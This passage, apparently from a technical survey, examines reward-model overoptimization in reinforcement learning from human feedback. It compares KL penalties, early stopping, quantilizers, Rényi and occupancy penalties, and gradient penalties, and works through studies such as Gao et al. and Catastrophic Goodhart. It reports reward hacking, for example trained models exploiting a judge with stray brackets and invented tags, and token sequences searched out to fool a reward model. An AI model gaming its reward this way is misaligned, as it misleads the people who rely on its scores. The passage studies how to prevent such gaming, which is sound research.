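| 2.5 | 1.28 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2.9 | 0.58 | 1 in a million |
| 3.0 | 0 | none |

The goal rises with the proxy up to a proxy score of about 2.1. Beyond that, the circle increasingly limits how large V can be, until at the rightmost point V can't be large at all. Searching through about a hundred points works well, but searching through a million achieves less than half as much.

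More than 99 percent of points lie below the turning point, so an authority that checked this proxy on a few hundred ordinary cases would find a strong correlation and little evidence that the proxy fails at extreme values. Shrinking every score equally wouldn't change the ranking, so restraint has to limit the search instead. Settling for a lower score can help here, though it doesn't under pure noise. For example, choosing a point that scores 2.1 over one that scores 2.9 gains 0.87 in true value.

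### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues' design, which uses a large reward model in place of human judges, has become the standard way to study this failure in language models. Their "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and judged 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They optimized language models against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

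The gain in the gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues picked the formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in tests up to n = 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

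They link α to regressional failure but attribute β mostly to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that longer is always better. Optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by slowing the eventual decline.

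The evidence does not support so clean a division. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their data. When a reader commented on a forum post by Leo Gao (username leogao), doubting that the effects separate so neatly, the reply was that apart from simple noise "the rest is a bit blurry". It is safer to treat β as a measure of how soon optimization becomes harmful than as a measure of one mechanism.

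If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. The gain in the goal peaks there at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence at that point is 2.5², or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. The gain is back to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. Getting that far by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice the compute required would stop anyone long before then, but reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way.

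The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so the limit doesn't have to be precise. Stopping at half the ideal KL divergence gives a gain of 1.14 instead of 1.25, and stopping at twice the ideal gives 1.04. The reinforcement learning curve is even flatter, and doubling the ideal KL divergence loses only 8 percent of the peak gain, whatever the curve's coefficients. Stopping at ten times the ideal, however, leaves the model worse than the base policy. A developer therefore needs to set the limit within a factor of two or three of the ideal, which would be easy if the ideal were the same for every project.

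A limit on distance from the base policy that is safe for one model may not be safe for another, even a larger or smaller one of the same family, though the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a different pattern for training that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the base policy. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without immediate collapse, but a model with 2.8 billion showed severe overoptimization at similar KL divergences.

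### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

A developer can limit how far a policy moves from the base policy by stopping the run early or adding a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalty strengths and found that a stronger penalty made a run settle closer to the base policy but did not change the gold score at any given distance. Early stopping alone could therefore reach the same combinations of distance and gold score. At the same distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores, which made those scores more misleading.

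Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. In the forum discussion, they said that some other settings had not produced it, although they had seen it again in other environments. They also said that "equivalent to early stopping" meant only that the gold score curves overlapped. They had not checked whether the two methods produced similar policies, and the different proxy scores suggest that the policies were not similar.

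A later experiment contradicts the equivalence. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on preferences supplied by GPT-4.1 Nano. Every run used early stopping, and some also used a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

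| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Early stopping only | Early stopping and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |

If the penalty only stopped the policy from moving too far, the last two columns should match. Some of the difference may come from tuning, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, and unpenalized runs have no such setting to tune. But the penalty helped at every size, and for the smallest model it accounted for the whole improvement. A penalty affects the direction of each update as well as the final distance, so a penalized run can take a different path.

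The penalty helped only when strange answers could earn a high reward. When Ackermann and colleagues used fixed rules to reward correct, properly formatted answers to grade-school mathematics problems, the penalty lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent and made almost no difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent without the penalty, but rose to 55.5 percent with it. Models trained without a penalty had begun to get high scores from the judge by using stray brackets and invented tags.

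Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the extremal mechanism more directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They collected the answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning and divided them into supported and unsupported ones. An answer counted as supported if every token was possible at that point, according to a model of the reward model's training data. They then compared each answer with one from the initial model to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and a gold model ranked the two answers the same way.

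They agreed 75.91 percent of the time on supported answers, about as often as on an ordinary test set, but only 58.10 percent of the time on unsupported answers, not far above chance. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

Dai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is poorly suited to this failure because it measures distance from the base policy rather than from the region covered by the proxy's training data, where the proxy is accurate. That region may extend far from the base policy in some directions and hardly at all in others. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy inside it also rules out good answers that the proxy could have scored correctly. They propose penalizing answers outside the region instead.

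*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage without repairing the proxy. That is true of the proxy but understates the benefit of restraint. If the proxy is more accurate near its data, a policy that stays there gets better guidance as well as less exposure to errors. Restraint can't make the proxy reliable farther from that data, so any better answers there stay out of reach.

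### Stopping where the path bends

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a geometric argument to derive a stopping rule that provably prevents performance on the goal from falling. The rule is for an agent that moves between a finite number of states, choosing an action in each and collecting rewards.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners, in many dimensions. Policies that never choose at random are at the corners.

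A reward function is also a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. A reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow, and a policy earns more the further it lies in the arrow's direction. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the goal's arrow measures how wrong the proxy is, once we remove any part of the rewards that no choice of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the proxy and the goal rank all policies in the same order.

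Suppose optimization starts inside the polytope and moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. At first the path follows the proxy's arrow, and the goal rises too as long as the angle between the proxy's arrow and the goal's is below 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a wall and turns to follow it in the direction that still raises the proxy most, which may lower the goal. Each further wall turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, so the risk of lowering the goal grows with optimization.

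In this picture the proxy is as accurate at the end of the path as at the start, since the angle between the arrows stays the same and only the available moves change. This picture is closer to Garrabrant's circle than to Gao and colleagues' reward models, which probably became less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, and the goal's arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, the goal's arrow leans directly away from the path, at an angle of φ + θ to it. The goal falls if this exceeds 90 degrees, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. Moving one unit along the path raises the proxy by cos φ times the length of its arrow, ‖U‖. The optimizer should therefore stop as soon as

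(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖U‖

With θ = 10 degrees, the path can turn up to 80 degrees from the proxy's arrow before the rule ends the run. With θ = 30 degrees, it can turn up to 60 degrees, and with θ = 90 degrees, any turn ends the run. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst-case outcome of any point on the path, as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling.

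They tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated ones. The rule prevented every drop in the goal, which otherwise rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs. But stopping early reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal.

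The rule can sacrifice a lot of reward because it guards against the worst goal that θ allows. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the path has turned 70 degrees. Each further unit of distance loses 0.17 units of reward if the goal's arrow leans away from the path, but gains 0.77 if it leans towards the path. Stopping there avoids the possible loss but gives up the larger possible gain. Four runs in five had no drop to prevent, so any reward given up in those runs brought no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

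### Where could a bound come from?

The guarantee holds only if θ is at least as large as the true angle between the proxy and the goal. Karwowski and colleagues knew this angle because they had constructed both, but a developer doesn't know it. If the developer assumes 10 degrees and the true angle is 30, the rule lets the path turn up to 80 degrees, although the goal can start to fall at 60. Just before stopping, the goal could be falling by 0.34 units per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues note that in the worst case the result is as bad as with no restraint. Too large a θ keeps the guarantee but stops the run sooner and loses more reward.

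One place to look for a bound is the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the goal values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in goal ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

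where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The term with M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best anyone can do is to choose the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm.

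Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should be roughly log(pM), so it should increase very little as data grows. They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels, though log M fit about as well for the smallest proxy. If the peak is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

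The formula gives only a rough size for the limit, because nobody knows p for a real model. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, and 5.7 if only one in a thousand is. In the theory, exceeding the limit wastes effort but does no harm. Aouad and colleagues' ideal proxy gives every answer missing from the comparisons an average score, so optimizing against it does not favor unfamiliar answers. This is the extreme case of shrinkage, in which an estimate with no data behind it equals the anchor. Real reward models extrapolate instead, which is how strange answers get high scores.

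A bound based on data also covers only the gap between the proxy and the labels. Adding comparisons can't reveal any difference between what labelers choose and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out this difference because their gold model defines the right answer.

Testing on held-out data did not reveal that Dai and colleagues' proxy was less accurate on unsupported answers, because its accuracy on the test set was about the same as on supported ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the related criticism that comparing average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones an optimizer will select.

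A developer could instead optimize gently, measure the goal with human ratings, and extrapolate. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, showed that repeated ratings of existing answers can predict the early gain before any optimization. Their formula, A√KL + B·KL, has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They checked their predictions only up to 0.10 nats and decline to forecast anything beyond, so their work does not support calculating a later peak from values of A and B estimated near the start.

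Their caution is justified. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain at 0.10 nats is 0.296. Suppose a developer knows α exactly but measures this gain as 0.306, an error of 0.01. The developer would then estimate β as 0.1 and place the peak at 25 nats, where the true gain has fallen to zero. An equal error in the other direction would place it at 2.8 nats. Even if the curve kept its shape, ratings would have to be extremely precise to locate a peak sixty times further out than the measurements.

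The remaining option is to measure the goal at the strength of optimization the developer intends to use. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this for best-of-n and similar methods. The developer scores a sample of answers with both the proxy and the true reward, then calculates the n at which the true reward peaks. This calibration is needed only once for a given model and proxy, but it requires true scores for answers that rank very high on the proxy.

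Optimization may also need no limit. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possibilities as n grows: performance on the true goal may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of the first. If a proxy overstates every answer's value by the same amount, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so restraint only reduces the value of the answer chosen.

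Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the goal can change direction at most once, for any bounded true reward. This would make calibration easier, since a developer who saw the goal fall after rising would know that it would never recover. But the theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose that answers have a value of 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles on the proxy or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The expected value rises from 0.40 for a single answer to 0.61 for best-of-3, falls to 0.05 for best-of-50, and rises again to 0.63 for best-of-1,000. For best-of-n, a limit of one turn is certain only if the average goal value turns at most once as proxy rank increases. A developer who doesn't know whether it does has to measure the goal across the whole range of n in use, because a rise or fall in one part of the range may not continue in the rest.

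## Does the kind of penalty decide whether restraint works?

Because KL divergence is an average over the new policy's answers, a policy can copy the base policy 999 times in 1,000, give an outlandish answer once, and still have a tiny KL divergence. This is a serious problem if a single answer can score far above the rest, and harmless otherwise.

### A large reward for a hundredth of a nat

Suppose that the proxy is the goal plus an error, and that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. The average error is then 2. Errors above 10,000 turn up once in 100 million answers, and they average 20,000 when they do. Now take a policy that gives one of these answers once in 1,000 and otherwise copies the base policy. It raises the average error, and with it the average proxy score, by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. Its KL divergence is

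0.001 · log(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

That is about a sixtieth of the distance for best-of-4. A rarer jump to a larger error can raise the average more over a smaller distance. If the policy gives an answer with an error above a million once in 10,000 times, the average rises by 200 and the distance is less than 0.002 nats.

The trick works only because large errors become rare slowly. If the error exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, raising its average by 20 would require at least 17 nats of KL divergence under any policy.

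Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general version. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The average of a light-tailed quantity, however, must return to the base policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. So if the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise without limit while the goal stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Strengthening the KL penalty doesn't rule it out, because the penalty multiplies a number already close to zero.

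Their second, much more favorable result is that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, then the goal's average value grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(U/β), then rescales. Since U is the sum of the goal V and the error X, the multiplier splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, each factor changes the distribution of only its own variable, so the error doesn't weaken the selection for higher V.

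For example, let V be normal with variance 1 and X normal with variance 4. The average goal under the best policy is then 1/β, the same as without error. The error only raises the KL divergence needed for that gain, from 0.5/β² to 2.5/β². Four fifths of that divergence comes from selecting for noise, as in ordinary regressional failure, but more optimization still helps.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

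Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens could have fit either a light or a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base policy by about 13 nats. That policy would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the policy in the example gains a lot of reward with little divergence. A stronger search might still find sequences that raise reward with less divergence.

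Light tails alone don't give the favorable result, which also needs independence, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the goal. They point out that Gao and colleagues saw the goal fall under optimization, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Their preferred explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad answers. (Gao and colleagues' reward models might instead have had heavy tails.)

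A weaker condition, that the error averages zero at every level of V, does not ensure that the average V keeps growing. Suppose that V is standard normal and the proxy is exact except for answers with V between −1 and 1, which carry a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large V, so a search for ever higher scores picks almost entirely from this noisy range. The average V then levels off at 1, not at 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because answers at the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given score. If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, the average V would settle at −1, below the base policy's average of 0.

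Catastrophic Goodhart is also only one possible outcome of training. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which could still raise the goal. In the worked example, the base policy would produce an error above 10,000 about once in 100 million answers, so a training run might never include one. If it did, a score of 10,000 among scores near 2 would be easy to spot in the logs.

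They consider the failure more likely when a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some training methods do. A hypothetical policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Under a fixed KL divergence, it can raise the reward by making the rare errors more extreme, but it then has to either lower ordinary quality or exploit errors less often. Once the reward is large, lowering ordinary quality reduces the reward less.

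A reward with an upper and lower limit prevents the unbounded version of the failure, so a verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 can't cause it. But clipping a reward has a drawback if extremes matter to the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one if both hit the lower limit.

### Capping how much likelier any answer can become

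Another approach limits the largest departure from the base policy instead of the average one. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

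The bound on harm follows in one line. If each option a has a cost c(a) of zero or more, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) · c(a) = (expected cost under the base policy) / q

where D is the base policy and Q is the quantilizer. Choosing from the top 10 percent multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1 percent multiplies it by at most 100. Nobody needs to know which options are harmful or what the proxy left out. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better on the proxy for the same worst-case bound on cost.

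In the earlier example, a jump that incurred little penalty made some answers 100,000 times as likely. If no answer could become more than 100 times as likely, errors above 10,000 could occur at most once in a million answers and would add only 0.02 to the average. Best-of-n limits these errors in the same way, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

A cap on harm doesn't ensure a benefit, though. Kwa and colleagues also studied optimization that keeps only answers above a proxy threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. They proved that if the error is independent of the goal value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average V to the base policy's level. For example, if V is standard normal and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², the average V is about 0.86 for the top fifth of answers by proxy score, 0.20 for the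 top 1 percent, and 0.02 for the top 0.01 percent. So even a quantilizer should avoid setting its threshold too high in this case.

The harm bound also rests on an assumption about what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy and an unmodelled part. If the unmodelled part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base policy, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. The blog post *when to use quantilization* argues that k should be small, because designers may forget some failures but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

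If the unmodelled part can be as high as c, the guarantee weakens by a further (1 − q)c/q. Suppose nine in ten lesson plans build friendships worth 5 points, one in ten does 45 points of damage, and the test measures neither. The unmodelled part averages zero under ordinary teaching, but a quantilizer that takes the top tenth of plans by test score could choose only damaging ones and lose 45 points. Carey proves that with no upper limit on unmodelled benefits, only pure imitation of the base policy has any guarantee.

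Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simple games. In one, the designer wants a car to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being further to the right, so an optimizer stays on the right-hand hill without going to the line. Quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three games. The strictest quantilizer, which used the top 1 percent, also did substantially better than plain imitation in a hopping task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers could only approximate the distribution they were meant to sample from, which may explain part of this gap.

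MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the caps multiply. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at 10 percent, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely.

### Penalties between an average and a cap

Rényi divergence fills the gap between KL divergence and a cap. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log E_π[(π/π₀)^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

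so it averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its log, which makes rare large ratios count for much more. As α approaches 1 it becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the log of the largest ratio, which is what a quantilizer caps. The policy in the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.01, a Rényi divergence of 4.6 at order 2, and 11.5 at infinite order.

How high the order must be depends on the tail of the error distribution. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on Rényi divergence of order α also limits the average error if the error raised to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average under the base policy. At order 2 the power is 2, and the average squared error in the worked example is barely infinite. At order 3 the power is 1.5, and the average of the error raised to that power is 4. A limit of 0.01 on the order-3 divergence keeps the average error below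 2.54, compared with 22 for the policy that had a KL divergence of 0.01 nats.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a limit of this kind in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, for errors whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t². The theorem bounds only the proxy reward, so it rules out an infinite proxy reward for a trivial departure but does not guarantee any gain in the goal.

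To test the idea, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to represent the goal. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the goal score rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it usually rose and leveled off. The same pattern appeared when they trained a model to search for nonsense tokens that fool a reward model.

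These comparisons don't fully separate the kind of penalty from its strength. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient, β = 1, throughout. Since Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence, a Rényi penalty restrains the policy more than a KL penalty with the same coefficient. A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented some of the collapse.

Chi-squared divergence, the average ratio minus one, is a version of order 2 and the most common alternative to KL. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses it to choose among sampled answers. In best-of-n, sampling more answers always means optimizing harder. With a chi-squared penalty, a developer can sample more answers without changing the strength of restraint.

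*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that the right penalty varies from prompt to prompt. Its method estimates the tail of the proxy scores for each prompt and moves between KL and chi-squared penalties accordingly. It did better than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the paper uses scores between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. Bounded scores can't have a heavy tail in Kwa and colleagues' sense, so these results don't test catastrophic Goodhart.

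### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

These penalties usually compare the probabilities of actions. When a policy takes many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a very different result. An insulin controller that sets each dose slightly too low stays close to the base policy at every step, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore penalize changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, which they call its occupancy measure.

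They start from how designers choose proxies. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together when people drive normally. An optimizer can raise average speed by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and the goal have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward and G its gain in the goal, each in standard deviations measured under the base policy. They prove that

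G ≥ (1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees that the goal has improved, and a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a goal gain of at least 0.375. With r = 0.3, the proxy gain would have to exceed 0.954, when the most that any policy could achieve at that distance is 1. The theorem doesn't promise that training will find a policy that passes the test, but a developer can check whether a given policy does.

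Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train instead against the worst reward function consistent with the correlation, which gives the bound

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the same example, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.375. But both bounds cross zero at a proxy gain of 0.6, and algebra shows that they always cross zero at the same point, so the newer bound doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement. Liu and colleagues did obtain better worst-case rewards in experiments across five environments. They also note that the correlation doesn't constrain the goal in states that the base policy never visits, so the goal could be arbitrarily bad there. Both guarantees cover only policies that avoid those states.

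An advantage of this approach is that r describes ordinary behavior, so a developer can estimate it by comparing the proxy with the goal on a sample from the base policy. But a sample can miss rare errors. Suppose a proxy is exact except for one answer, which the base policy gives once in 100 million times and which the proxy overrates by 10,000. If the goal has a variance of 1, this answer doubles the proxy's variance and lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71. A sample of a thousand answers would almost certainly show a correlation of 1, and the formula would then give a penalty of zero.

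Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments in four environments with many steps, including a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
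|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevented the disastrous results of unrestrained training, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalizing actions did little more than return the base policy. Using chi-squared instead of KL made almost no difference when the penalty applied to actions. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from applying the penalty to occupancy instead, while in the gridworld most of it came from adding chi-squared.

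Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, but chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of coefficients. For a language model that gives a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a small difference given that the KL runs varied by 0.27. The distinction between actions and occupancy should matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

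### Penalizing sharp peaks instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues don't rely on distance. They argue that exploited rewards are often sharp peaks, where a slight change to an answer makes its score jump, as when one odd arrangement of brackets fools a judge. Suppose the true quality of two very similar answers can differ by at most 0.2, but the proxy scores them 2 points apart. A reward model converts a gap in scores into a predicted preference, so it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time, but the true figure can't exceed 55 percent. So the proxy must be wrong about this pair. The more such pairs a policy produces, the larger the proxy's error must be.

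A gradient penalty is meant to steer training away from sharp peaks in the average reward. Training maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of the squared length of its gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward changes as the model's parameters change and tends to be large near a sharp peak. Moving the parameters a short way along the gradient and computing the gradient again gives an estimate of the penalty's effect. This increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

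The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in every comparison. In the table, the preference figures are percentage win rates against reference answers, and the mathematics figures are percentage accuracy.

| Task | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 0.5 billion | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Preferences | 1.5 billion | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Preferences | 3 billion | 52.8 | 59.2 |
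| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With fixed rules, the gradient penalty also beat training without any penalty, but the KL penalty did not. The gradient penalty helped most when the reward model or judge was weak.

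Ackermann and colleagues reached a similar result indirectly by replacing the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so that the KL penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the policy. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward stopped rising, the gradient shrank, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current answers, so the reward model was more accurate at the start of the next round.

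On a summarization task, resets raised the share of comparisons won from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model. They made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that already won 82.5 percent. On the preference task in the table, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for the two smaller models and worse for the largest.

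In theory, ten rounds of resets lead to the same best policy as a single KL penalty one tenth as strong, but no strength of the ordinary penalty matched the resets on summarization. The path that training took evidently mattered as well as how far it was allowed to go. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty does no more than early stopping.

The theory behind the gradient penalty applies to continuous actions, but language models choose among discrete tokens. The theory also assumes that similar answers have similar true quality. Whether that assumption holds depends on what counts as similar, since changing one digit in mathematics can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

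A more basic limit is that a proxy can be wrong without being sharp. If a reward model gives slightly more credit for each additional sentence, its scores rise smoothly even as answers become too long for anyone to want to read. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover regions that are flat but wrong. It could even push a policy into one, where the small gradient would be falsely reassuring, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

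### What each penalty assumes about the error

A developer can partly check some of these assumptions by sampling scores to look at the tail or by measuring a correlation under the base policy. It is much harder to establish whether errors are independent of the goal, or are always sharp, because that depends on answers the base policy rarely gives.

| Penalty or limit | What it limits | What it needs to be true |
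|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average log ratio | The error is light-tailed and, for the goal to keep rising, independent of the goal |
| Quantilizer | Largest ratio | Unmodelled harm is small on average under the base policy, and unmodelled benefits are limited |
| Rényi divergence of order α | Average of the ratio to the power α − 1 | The error to the power α/(α − 1) has a finite average, which limits the proxy's inflation only |
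| Chi-squared on occupancy | Average ratio over visited states and actions | The proxy and goal have finite variance and a known positive correlation, and the policy avoids states that the base policy never visits |
| Gradient norm | How fast the average reward changes with the parameters | Errors are sharp peaks, and the goal varies smoothly |

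## Does restraint help when raising the proxy does not cause the goal to rise?

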